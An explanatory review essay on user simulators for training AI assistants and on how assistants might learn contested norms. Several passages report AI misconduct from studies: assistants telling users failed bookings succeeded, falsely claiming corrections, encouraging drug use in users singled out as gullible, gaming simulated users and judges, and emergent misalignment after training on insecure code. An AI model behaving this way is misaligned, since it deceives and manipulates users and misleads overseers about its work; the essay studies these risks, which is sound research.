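*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh et al., 2026) shows how much the choice of simulated user affects an assistant's success rate. An assistant running on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of its τ-bench tasks when real people played the customers, 82.4% to 84.4% when three leading models did, and about 48% when two small Qwen models did. An assistant trained only with the leading models' pleasant customers would seldom experience the failures it most needs to learn from.

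### MIMESIS

MIMESIS is also the name of the user simulator that Phan and colleagues trained at Meta. Its larger version has nine billion parameters and learned in three steps:

1. *Conversations.* The model learns to predict the user's next message in 21.2 million examples of people talking to chatbots.
2. *Thoughts.* In another 2,155 conversations, people had reported why they sent their messages and what they made of the replies. From these reports, the model learns to write a private thought before each message. The assistant sees only the message.
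3. *Rewards.* The model practises 24 kinds of simulation task and gets a score for each attempt. One of them trains realistic behaviour.

For the realistic-behaviour task, GPT-5.6 searched the 2,155 conversations for uncooperative users and sorted their behaviour into 13 kinds. In 41% of the cases, users judged an answer by criteria they had never mentioned. Others added requirements once the work was under way, didn't answer questions, kept asking for something impossible, or left out information and then blamed the assistant for not guessing it. Users also switched goals suddenly, kept adding restrictions, made false claims, complained without saying what was wrong, dropped the matter halfway, contradicted themselves, asked for too much at once, or belittled the assistant. Most of this is ordinary vagueness, so a realistic user isn't necessarily badly behaved.

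The simulator then plays customers who each have one of these behaviours, except for a third who have none. A language model scores each conversation from 0 to 1 on whether the behaviour appears (e), whether it comes at a suitable point (p), how natural the customer sounds (n) and whether the customer sticks to the facts of the case (c):

behaviour reward = (2.0e + 1.5p + 1.0n + 0.5c) / 5

The program halves the reward if the simulator describes the behaviour without showing it. Early in training, 41% of the simulator's attempts did this, with lines such as "as a frustrated customer, I will now...". Errors about the facts of the case have little effect on the reward. A simulated customer who withholds an order number at exactly the right moment, in perfectly natural words, but gives somebody else's name would still score 0.9.

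The reward also doesn't depend on how often real customers do these things. Two thirds of the practice customers were difficult, whereas GPT-5.6 found 862 cases in 2,155 conversations. The task therefore teaches the simulator how to be difficult, but not how often to be difficult.

Phan and colleagues write the whole design as two objectives. Training adjusts the simulator's parameters, φ, to make this as large as possible:

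J_sim(φ) = E_{c ~ D_sim} E_{ρ ~ P_φ(·|c)} [ R_sim(c, ρ) ]

E stands for an average, c is a task drawn from the simulator's set of tasks, D_sim, and ρ is what the simulator produces in that task. R_sim is the reward for simulating well. The researchers then freeze the simulator's parameters at their final values, φ̂, and adjust the assistant's parameters, θ, to maximise

J_agent(θ; φ̂) = E_{c ~ D_agent} E_{τ ~ P_{θ,φ̂}(·|c)} [ R_agent(c, τ) ]

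Here τ is a complete conversation between the assistant and the frozen simulator, and R_agent is the reward for the assistant's performance. The training rewards neither decency in the simulator nor realism in the assistant. The assistant reads the user's messages but isn't trained to produce them, so it can encounter many insulting customers without practising insults.

When MIMESIS played the τ-bench customers, the assistant's success rate differed from its rate with real people by about 7 percentage points, averaged across groups of easier and harder tasks. The difference was 19 to 21 points when the leading models played the customers, and 8 points between different groups of people. A language model could still tell MIMESIS's conversations from human ones far more often than chance. By these measures, MIMESIS was about as difficult to serve as real customers but not very believable.

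MIMESIS can also exaggerate how people behave. One τ-bench customer is a private person who wants to swap a desk lamp for the cheapest one available. The human who played him asked why the assistant needed his name and postcode, then gave them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave them as soon as the assistant asked. MIMESIS kept refusing and eventually asked for a transfer.

Phan and colleagues used the frozen simulator, MIMESIS, to train a small assistant, Qwen3-8B, on five kinds of task. They then tested it on those and three other kinds, with nine simulated users not used in training. The assistant's average score was 18.5 before training, 26.1 after training with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user, and 29.5 after training with MIMESIS. With all nine test users, it scored higher after training with MIMESIS than with GPT-5.5, by 1.5 to 4.6 points.

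The score rose further, to 31.1, when another model read the simulated user's private thoughts after each exchange and wrote a note on how the assistant could have done better. Training then favoured the words to which a copy of the assistant assigned a higher probability after reading the note. Phan and colleagues didn't test the assistant with people, though. All nine test users were language models, which may share habits that people don't have.

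### Assistants tested with people

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant, with two language models rating the conversations, and varied only the simulated user. In some versions a chatbot played the user, and in another the same chatbot did so after further training on real users' messages.

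The researchers then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two of the assistants side by side. People chose the better answer at each turn, for at least five turns. They preferred the assistant trained with realistic users to the untrained one in 58.1% of comparisons, and to the one trained with role-played users in 57.3%. The assistant trained with role-played users did no better than the untrained one (50.6%).

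Automatic tests help explain why developers might not notice this. The first column of figures below shows how many requirements the assistants met on requests from real users. The other two show ratings out of 100 in conversations with simulated users.

| Simulated user in training | Requirements met | Rating with role-played users | Rating with new realistic users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 68.5 | 61.1 |
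| Chatbot playing a user | 53.6% | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| Chatbot continuing from a real first message | 56.6% | 87.6 | 74.7 |
| Chatbot with a described personality | 57.7% | 87.6 | 76.8 |
| Chatbot trained on real users' messages | 61.5% | 88.7 | 82.8 |

All four trained assistants look equally good with role-played users. Using a larger model trained on real messages to play the user brought a significant improvement, but using a larger chatbot did not.

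The realistic users helped most with creative writing and made no significant difference in maths or coding, where an answer is right or wrong regardless of who asks. Training simulators on real messages also may not suit every task. Zhou and colleagues scored UserLM, a simulator trained in a similar way, at only 62.0 for its resemblance to customers.

Other researchers make simulated users uncooperative on purpose. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, built users who ask for unavailable services, wander off topic, lose patience or send unfinished messages, but still supply everything the task requires. Wandering off topic reduced success rates the most, by 29.1% on average. Impatient users made assistants apologise much more, which used up the assistants' limited number of steps.

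Shim and colleagues trained a small model only with cooperative users. It succeeded in 91.6% of conversations with such users, but in 61.2% of conversations when users asked for unavailable services. Training it with uncooperative users raised that 61.2% to 85.7%, and raised the average across all five kinds of user from 78.8% to 86.9%.

Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, tested this kind of training with people. They used an automated search to write instructions for simulated customers who are difficult in human-like ways. Then 36 people held 239 chats with two versions of an assistant. The version trained partly with these customers completed 36.4% of tasks, compared with 29.5% for the other, and its rate of unwanted actions was 10.2%, compared with 18.6%. Each version had only about 120 chats, so some of the difference could be chance. But the lower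 rate of unwanted actions comes closer to showing better conduct than any other result here, because an assistant that changes people's bookings against their wishes wrongs them.

### What the assistant's reward leaves out

An assistant's reward usually measures success at a task. On τ-bench, the assistant succeeds if the company's database ends in exactly the right state and the customer has received all the information requested (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026, *Lost in Simulation*). An assistant could be condescending throughout and still succeed. Zhou and colleagues found that this measure was largely unrelated to how people rated the conversations.

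People's ratings would not always reflect other people's interests either. A manager might give a high rating to a kitchen rota that assigns the intern to every day, and simulating the manager more accurately wouldn't help the intern. A developer could add a moral principle to the reward, as Tennant and colleagues did for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but would have to choose the principle and defend it.

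In one of Phan and colleagues' training tasks, the assistant must argue a user out of an opinion, and its reward depends on how far the user's opinion moves. A misleading argument gets the same reward as an honest one if it moves the opinion equally far. The assistant trained with MIMESIS did better at this task than the one trained with GPT-5.5 for all eight test users that would play the part, but it didn't consistently improve on its own performance before training. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that rewards for task success can favour manipulation, and that they didn't measure the effects on users' autonomy, trust or long-term welfare.

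Realistic users also have weaknesses that an assistant can exploit. In one real conversation, an assistant told someone learning English that it had corrected missing commas in two sentences, although it hadn't added any. The learner thanked it. When MIMESIS played the learner, it thanked the assistant too, whereas three leading models pointed out the mistake. MIMESIS was the more accurate simulator here, but an assistant rewarded for this user's satisfaction would not have been penalised for its false claim.

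Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, using simulated users' approval and disapproval as the reward (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip and failed. Users reacted badly when told about errors and couldn't see the booking system, so the assistant learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement.

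Even when only 2% of the users rewarded such encouragement, the assistant learned to recognise them from background details suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on it, and behaved properly with everybody else. Adding safety examples to the training reduced the harm only a little but improved the assistant's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using a language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Williams and colleagues designed the users' reactions themselves and call some of them unrealistic. Their experiment shows what an assistant can learn from vulnerable users, but not how many real users are vulnerable in these ways.

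An accurate simulation can even make misconduct more effective. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences would prefer. When real people compared sales pitches that one of the models wrote before and after training, they chose the later version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), so the simulated customers had predicted real preferences fairly well. But after training, the share of that model's pitches that misrepresented the product also rose, from 2.28% to 2.60%.

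Harmful content increased in 18 of El and Zou's 20 comparisons, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The amounts were mostly small. The largest relative increase was in one model's social media posts, where false information rose from 1.66% to 4.79%.

Some weaknesses exist only in the simulator. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes assistants that learned to exploit a simulated user's predictable phrasing, for example to get extra hints. Their rewards rose while their real ability declined, and more varied simulated users reduced the problem. Simulators can also exploit their own rewards. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), simulators learned within 75 training steps to get top marks for naturalness from a fixed judge by writing much longer messages in shorter conversations. The researchers address this by continuing to retrain the judge.

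### When trained misconduct spreads

Using one model as both simulator and assistant would save money, but training it to imitate bad users might make it a worse assistant. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes the experiment that raised this kind of worry, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it. The models then also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it occurs in models of different families and sizes, but its cause is still disputed.

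The effect can be large. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers one explanation. Training on bad data in four unrelated subjects drew on the same small part of the model's internal activity, a kind of bad character that was present before the training. Blocking this activity during training reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%. Adding it to a copy that hadn't been trained on the bad data raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects made the misalignment worse. If this explanation is right, a model that learns to lie and belittle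 people while playing a customer, in conversations on every subject, might do some of the same as an assistant.

But when Betley and colleagues presented the insecure code as material for a security course, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. Whether misbehaviour spreads seems to depend on the apparent intention behind the examples. A model that learns to treat the user's part as a role might therefore show bad manners only when playing it. Most of the 13 behaviours in MIMESIS are also much milder than planting security flaws. None of these studies trained one model to play both user and assistant, so the size of the risk is unknown.

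Until someone tests this, separate models are the safer choice, but they don't protect an assistant whose own reward encourages misconduct. El and Zou looked for harmful content in the same kinds of message their models had trained on, so their results don't show whether a model that learns to exaggerate the merits of electronics also becomes less honest about other things.

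## Which norm should be learned when groups disagree?

Whoever writes an assistant's reward has to decide what good conduct is, and the people the assistant deals with may disagree about that. A *contested norm* is one on which groups, or members of one group, disagree. How a program should handle a contested norm depends partly on where the disagreement lies.

Sometimes each group has its own norm. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that Japanese people sit farther apart in conversation than Venezuelans do, with Americans in between. A robot doesn't need to choose between these norms, because it can keep one distance in Osaka and another in Caracas. Knowing the group doesn't help when its members disagree with each other. If a café's regulars are divided over tipping, an assistant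 that knows which café it is in still doesn't know whether to tip.

Norms can also change quickly, as when people began wearing masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Leibo and colleagues describe how a norm can collapse when many people dislike it but keep quiet because they expect disapproval. In the office where everyone stays until seven, one worker might leave at five without trouble, and within a month most of the others might follow. A simulation based on last year's records would not show that this change was coming.

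### Who takes part, who starts and which model plays everyone

Researchers can settle a dispute by choosing which agents to simulate. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) simulated a technology forum on Voat, a website similar to Reddit. They chose a model without the usual safety training because aligned models tend towards politeness and consensus. To match the forum's politics, they gave every agent one of four right-of-centre outlooks. This made sense for copying the forum, but a program that learned norms from the simulation would have no left-wing objections to those norms in its training data.

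It also matters who starts the conversation, as the norm entrepreneurs' success with tipping in Ren and colleagues' café suggests.

The choice of model can matter even when nobody campaigns. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five rounds, and its instructions didn't mention a wider population. The agents still all settled on a single letter out of ten in tests with each of four models. With one of the models, even 200 agents reached agreement.

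The researchers limited the choice to Q and M to see which letter would win. They first asked each model to choose thousands of times without any history, and found no statistically significant preference. Then they ran 40 populations for each model.

| Model playing all the agents | Chose M without any history | Populations that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
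| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

The result for Claude could be luck, since a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, but the other three results can't be. Ashery and colleagues call this a "collective bias", and they traced how it arises in Llama 3.1. After one round, an agent almost always keeps a letter that matched and drops one that didn't, whether the letter is M or Q. The difference appears after two failures. An agent that played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, goes back to M 85% of the time. An agent with the mirror-image history goes back to Q only 45% of the time. M therefore gets slightly more matches, agents keep the letters that match, and the advantage grows until nobody plays Q.

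Testing a single agent would not reveal this bias, because it depends on a history of play with others. Switching to a base model doesn't remove it. The base version of Llama 3.1 had no preference between two random strings of characters at the start, but after a single round it preferred one of them 63% of the time.

Early luck can still decide the outcome when the model treats two options nearly alike. Llama 3 populations choosing between the letters F and J settled on F in 24 of 40 runs, which is well within the range of chance, but those choosing between the names Alice and Bob settled on Alice every time.

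### How many campaigners does it take?

Ashery and colleagues also tested how hard it is to overturn a convention. They started with populations that had already agreed on one letter and added a *committed minority* of agents that always play the other letter. The table shows how large this minority had to be before everyone else switched.

| Model | To replace M with Q | To replace Q with M |
|---|---|---|
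| Llama 3 70B | 12.5% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42% | 0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 67% | 46% |

Llama 3.1's populations gave up Q without any campaigners, while Llama 2's gave up M only when campaigners made up two thirds of the population. In a similar experiment with people, which the researchers cite, the threshold was about 25%. Observers of real social change have suggested figures from 0.3% to 40%, so people don't have a single threshold either. But someone using such a simulation to estimate how many campaigners could end the custom of tipping in a town might get almost any answer by changing the model.

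Nobody has a reason to care whether the letter Q or M becomes the norm, but waiters care a great deal about tips. Ashery and colleagues paired agents at random, never mixed models within a population, and left norms with real stakes to future work. Stakes might outweigh a model's slight preferences, or the model might have much stronger preferences about tipping than about letters. Until someone measures this, researchers who find that a norm emerges in a simulation should at least repeat the simulation with other models.

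### Simulated members of real groups

Researchers could also try to restore the missing disagreement by giving the agents different identities. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested how well models take on such identities. The study used four models from 2023, including GPT-4, and 3,200 human participants. The 16 identities covered race, gender, age and disability in the United States. Some participants answered questions as members of a group, and others as they imagined a member would. The researchers then measured which set of answers each model's answers resembled more.

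When asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society, models playing people with impaired vision gave answers that were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons (four models, each with six measures of similarity). For models playing non-binary people, it was 16 of 24. On immigration, GPT-4 in the role of a person with impaired vision mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", which sounds like a sighted person's idea of what a blind person would say.

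The problem did not appear when models judged whether a message was offensive. The assigned identity made little difference to their answers, which resembled those of outsiders no more than those of insiders. Using a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" often brought the answers closer to what Black men said about themselves.

The models' answers also varied too little. A hundred answers from either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible positions. Raising the randomness of GPT-4's output didn't fix this. When the randomness was high enough to make its wording as varied as people's, GPT-4 wrote nonsense, and its opinions still varied less than theirs.

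Wang and colleagues blame these faults on how developers train models. Text rarely states who wrote it, so a passage that mentions a blind person is often written by someone else. Training also rewards a model for predicting the most likely continuation, which favours a group's most typical opinion. They therefore expect newer models trained in the same way to have the same faults. The models they tested are old, but Hu and colleagues also found that models from 2024 and 2025 did worse when they imitated particular groups.

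When a norm is contested, these faults distort the disagreement. If 70% of a group's members favour tipping but nearly all its simulated members do, the simulation hides the disagreement within the group. If another group leans the other way, the program's data will show two united groups when both are divided. Simulated opponents of tipping might also give the reasons that supporters attribute to them, such as meanness, when many real opponents think employers should pay proper wages.

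### A 60–40 split over tipping

Suppose a program somehow gets accurate figures on what the 100 regular customers of a small café chain think about tipping. Sixty think that customers ought to tip, and forty think they ought not to, because tips let the owner underpay the staff. Each customer pays one bill a day through an automated assistant, which doesn't know which customer holds which view.

The assistant could learn to follow the majority and always tip, which settles 60 bills the way the customer thinks right but goes against the wishes of the other 40 customers every day. This policy also treats a 60 to 40 split the same as unanimous support, and when opinion is close, an error in estimating support can reverse it. If a simulation underestimated support by 11 percentage points, the assistant would never tip.

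It could instead learn to reproduce the split and tip at random on 60% of bills. This looks fairer to the minority, but it satisfies fewer people:

0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 36 + 16 = 52 bills

On average, 24 supporters of tipping leave nothing and 24 opponents leave a tip. The waiters' pay now depends on a random number. The assistant's behaviour matches the overall figures, but no customer believes in tipping 60% of the time.

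The assistant could instead act by local context. Suppose the chain has two branches with 50 regulars each, and 45 of them favour tipping at the harbour branch but only 15 at the station. An assistant that tips at the harbour and not at the station settles 45 + 35 = 80 of the 100 bills the way the customers think right. This works because most of the disagreement is between the two branches. If 30 of the 50 regulars favoured tipping at each branch, the assistant would tip everywhere and settle only 60 bills that way. Even when it settles 80, it overrules 20 customers. It would also follow a bad local custom, such as tipping only white waiters, if most regulars at the station did so.

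The assistant could also ask each customer, and would then do what all 100 approve of. Asking is often the best solution when a decision affects only the person who makes it, but a tip also affects the waiter. These figures count only whether the assistant did what customers approve of, so they leave out the waiter's view and don't measure whether the assistant's choice was correct.

### Kinds of pluralism

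In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three ways in which a model can take account of people's different values:

- *Distributional pluralism.* The model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.
- *Steerable pluralism.* The model answers faithfully from a particular perspective when someone specifies it, such as a culture, a philosophy or one person's values.
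- *Overton pluralism.* The model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in politics for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable.

The assistant that tips on 60% of bills is distributionally pluralistic. The one that adapts to each branch is steerably pluralistic, with the branch as the perspective. The one that always tips isn't pluralistic. Sorensen and colleagues object that common training methods have the same fault, because they fit a model to average preferences and treat disagreement as noise.

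Overton pluralism has no counterpart among the three tipping policies because it concerns what a model says. If a customer asks whether to tip, a good answer can explain both views, but when the bill comes, the assistant has to either tip or not. A simulated agent also has to choose one option whenever it acts.

Sorensen and colleagues point out weaknesses in all three kinds of model. A distributional model repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and somebody has to choose which population it represents. A steerable model may reduce a group to a stereotype, and somebody has to decide which perspectives to allow. An Overton model may create a false balance by presenting a fringe view beside a well-supported one. To avoid this, they suggest stating how much support each answer has, although models at the time did this badly.

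Later work has tried to build and measure such models. One method, Modular Pluralism, combines a general model with smaller ones that represent particular communities. *VITAL* (2025) tested it on health questions and found that prompting alone covered the range of values better. On opinion polls and moral questions, too, ordinary models came closer to the population's answers than the more complex techniques. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several views, so it doesn't need separate community models. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument that ordinary alignment already gives some Overton pluralism, since longer answers usually include a few perspectives.

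A model can also give the answers a group wants without following the group's reasons. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how well models follow the decision processes of different organisations. In one field, models that differed greatly in how well they followed these processes were about equally accurate in their final decisions. One assistant might skip the tip at the station because the regulars want the owner to pay proper wages, and another because it has learned that the regulars are stingy. Both would produce the same bills, but they would answer differently if the owner asked whether customers would accept higher prices to fund better wages.

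### Finding out whom a group follows

Many groups have a person or body that settles disagreements, such as a manager, a court or a council of elders. A newcomer who knows whose decisions the group accepts doesn't have to infer every rule from behaviour, and can keep up when the rules change. But several people may claim authority while the group listens to only one of them, or to none.

*Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that tries to work out which norm to learn. The agent is placed in Skymeadow, a simulated farming community with up to five crops. At the start of each round, one or more chieftains announce what everyone should harvest. The other agents follow scripts and criticise those that pick the wrong crop. The learning agent runs on GPT-4 and starts with little more than the instruction to "be a good citizen".

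Before the newcomer acts, the *normative module* uses the language model to predict whether the community would criticise each possible action and whether each chieftain would. It then applies the *weighted majority algorithm*, which lowers a source's weight each time the source is wrong. Suppose three chieftains recommend apples, plums and peaches respectively, each starts with a weight of 1, and every wrong prediction halves that chieftain's weight. If the villagers keep criticising anyone who doesn't pick apples, the weights after four rounds are 1, 1/16 and 1/16. The apple chieftain has 89% of the total weight, so the newcomer follows that chieftain's recommendation.

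In the first experiment, there was one chieftain whom all the villagers ignored. With only one villager present, the newcomer with the module still often obeyed the chieftain, and did so more when there were more crops to choose from. With five villagers it almost completely stopped. A newcomer without the module went on obeying, even though nobody else did and the others criticised it. (In one printed conversation from Skymeadow, four agents argue for a more diverse harvest, and then all of them pick bananas.)

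In the second experiment, several chieftains competed, but all the villagers followed the same one. The newcomer with the module picked the approved crop at least 90% of the time in every version. A newcomer without the module often failed to settle on that crop, especially when there were few villagers to criticise it.

The experiments are small, with three repetitions each, and the villagers never disagree with one another. Sarkar and colleagues didn't test a village in which 60% follow one chieftain and 40% follow another. An agent that learned only from how often it expected criticism would probably side with the larger group, which again amounts to the majority policy. The module is useful where a group has already agreed on who decides.

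The method also can't determine whether the authority deserves to be followed. In Skymeadow, this hardly matters because any crop will do as long as everyone picks the same one. At the engineering firm, the method would correctly identify the manager as the authority, even though that manager tells everyone to keep quiet about faked safety tests. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to choose or manipulate institutions for antisocial purposes.

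### Are all norms local?

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think AI should fit in with local norms because there is no better standard. In their theory, a behaviour is *appropriate* when it fits what people expect in a particular setting. Among strangers, norms determine what is appropriate, and a norm exists when a widely shared pattern of approval and disapproval encourages a behaviour. Some norms are too fine-grained to write down. For example, leaving no tip is unacceptable in many places, but nobody can state exactly how much to leave for every meal. On this view, calling a norm moral means saying that the community approves of it and pushing others to comply.

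The theory rejects the hope that people would all agree if they only knew more and thought longer. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, call this hope the "Axiom of Rational Convergence". They point to disagreements that survive education, information and time to think. Societies hold together anyway, they argue, because courts, legislatures and habits of compromise keep the disagreements peaceful. They propose four principles for AI systems:

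1. Give the system plenty of information about its setting.
2. Let communities shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
3. Have the system keep learning from approval and disapproval.
4. Divide decisions about its behaviour among users, developers, platforms and regulators.

The theory fits tipping well. It also explains why one model can't please everybody, since a joke that works in a comedy-writing tool may be offensive from a technical support assistant. The third principle is riskier, because an assistant that learns from approval may learn to manipulate the people giving feedback. Leibo and colleagues recommend using many independent sources of feedback because these are harder to manipulate.

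The opposing view is that some norms bind every group, whatever its members think. Kim and colleagues' autonomy principle is meant to be one of them. Leibo and colleagues reject the claim that people everywhere share a core of moral rules, and with it the moral–conventional distinction. They add that people can't tell which of their own rules are essential and which are silly, because breaking either kind brings the same punishment. The punishment is the same, but people can use other evidence. In the foraging game with two forbidden berries, someone could find out which is poisonous by studying what happens to those who eat them.

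Slavery is the hardest case for the local view. Leibo and colleagues say in their 2024 paper that people once considered it appropriate, and that being appropriate doesn't make something morally good. But their theory offers little basis for saying that slavery was wrong by any standard beyond a community's own. In 2025, they denied that "anything goes", because principles such as the condemnation of war crimes protect coexistence between groups. This helps at the engineering firm, where the wider society's laws forbid faked tests. It helps less when the wider society supports the injustice, because a slave society can have working courts and legislatures and remain stable for generations.

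Defenders of universal norms must also say which norms are universal. Leibo and colleagues warn that supposedly neutral principles reflect the assumptions of the people who write them, and that a developer who builds them into a widely used system imposes them on everyone else. The 2024 paper nevertheless leaves open whether every lasting society needs some norms, such as limiting harm within the group. Even if so, this would show only that societies need those norms to survive, and many societies have protected their members while enslaving outsiders.

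### Choosing principles by a fair procedure

Gabriel (2020) takes a third position in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*. Even someone who had found the true moral theory couldn't expect to persuade everyone else of it, so building it into a powerful system would mean imposing it on those who didn't accept it. Gabriel therefore asks how people who still disagree could fairly choose principles for AI, and considers three procedures.

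The first is to look for an *overlapping consensus*, a set of principles that people accept for different reasons. Both sides of the tipping dispute might agree that waiters should earn a decent wage and that customers should know the full price in advance. For AI in general, Gabriel suggests human rights, which have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid things, such as violence, and give little guidance beyond that. Agreement can also be superficial. A review of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI found that they converged on five principles, including fairness, but differed over what these mean. Companies wrote more of the guidelines than any other kind of organisation, and Africa and South America were underrepresented.

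Another procedure is John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. Someone who might be the intern is unlikely to choose the rule that the intern washes everybody's cups. Someone who could be a customer, a waiter or the owner might prefer a fixed service charge to tips. The procedure is hypothetical, though, so somebody has to work out what people would choose.

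People could also simply vote. Gabriel notes that voting runs into paradoxes that theorists have studied since the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. Suppose the café's customers can choose between tips, a service charge and neither, and they form three groups of equal size:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tips | Service charge | Neither |
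| B | Service charge | Neither | Tips |
| C | Neither | Tips | Service charge |

Two thirds prefer tips to a service charge, two thirds prefer a service charge to neither, and two thirds prefer neither to tips. If the café votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever chooses the order of the votes decides the result, much as the designer of a simulation can.

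Gabriel's position isn't neutral between the other two, because the procedures assume that people are free and equal. This moral premise is meant to hold for every group, though a slaveholder would deny it. Gabriel also accepts that developers may have to build in constraints against oppressive practices, even ones a society widely supports, and wants any procedure to allow for the possibility that nearly everyone is wrong. But the premise leaves many questions open, including whether to tip.

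Gabriel values voting partly because it shows that people have actually endorsed a principle. That endorsement makes the principle binding in a way that a good argument alone doesn't. Simulated customers could help the café's owner think of options that nobody had suggested, such as the service charge, but their votes can't replace those of the real customers and waiters, who would have to live with the result.

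## How can a learned norm be checked for correctness?

A vote by the café's customers and waiters would show which norm they endorse, but they could still endorse an unfair one, such as giving the newest waiter no share of the tips. Checking whether a norm is fair is harder than checking whether a simulation is believable or accurate. Researchers can ask viewers to rate a simulation's believability and can test its accuracy against real behaviour, but nobody has a record of what people ought to do. Two people who disagree about the newest waiter's share may agree on every fact about the café, in which case more observation won't settle their dispute.

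Developers therefore compare learned norms with a substitute, usually labels or ratings from people or from other models.

### Judging facts and judging violations

Factual labels look like the safest substitute. If an office has a written rule against leaving dirty cups in the sink, a program could record whether a cup is dirty and where it is, then apply the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this method gives the same verdicts as people would.

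They wrote four codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. Each code listed three features, any one of which broke the rule. The pet code, for example, excluded dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. The researchers collected 2,000 photos or comments for each code and had 20 people label every item in each of two ways:

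- *Descriptive labels.* People said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers then counted a violation if a person had ticked any of the three.
- *Normative labels.* People read the rule and said whether the item broke it, then ticked the features that justified their answer.

The descriptive labels produced more violations under all four codes, although the two methods should logically agree. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothes and comments and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. A 15-point gap can reverse a majority. For example, 12 of 20 people might call a dog large, while only 9 of 20 say that it breaks the rule.

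The second group knew what the labels were for, which might have explained the gap. So the researchers told a third group the purpose, such as finding dogs suited to small indoor spaces, but still asked only about features. This group's labels also differed from the normative ones. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge whether a rule was broken, because a wrong verdict could harm someone.

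Models trained on the descriptive labels were also harsher than models trained on normative labels. They wrongly reported more violations and predicted people's verdicts less accurately. The loss of accuracy was as large as the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the labels or discarding at least half of the data. The models were small and old, but the error came from the labels, so a newer model trained on the same labels would probably learn it too.

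Simulations make this mistake tempting because the program already records where every cup is at every moment, so factual labels take no extra work. If a simulated worker puts a cup in the sink to answer the phone and washes it two minutes later, a label computed from the log could mark this as a violation, though few of the worker's colleagues would. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend asking people whether a rule has been broken, and publishing the question's wording with the data.

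Even the normative labels concern only whether somebody broke a given rule. If the rule is that the intern washes everybody's cups, a labeller will report that an intern who went home on time instead of washing them broke it. That label would be correct, but it wouldn't show whether the rule was fair.

### Benchmarks and approval ratings

Moral benchmarks, sets of questions with answers from human labellers, come closer to testing correctness because the labellers judge the conduct itself. But a high score shows only that a model agrees with the labellers, as with Delphi's 92.8%. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that models predict a group's average rating of everyday behaviour better than individual people do. By that measure, someone who is right when the group is wrong scores badly, and the one person at the engineering firm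 who thinks colleagues should report faked safety tests would score worst.

A model can also match the labellers' answers without relying on the same reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three people and several models each answer 500 questions from the ETHICS benchmark. The three leading models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of the questions, about as often as the people agreed with one another.

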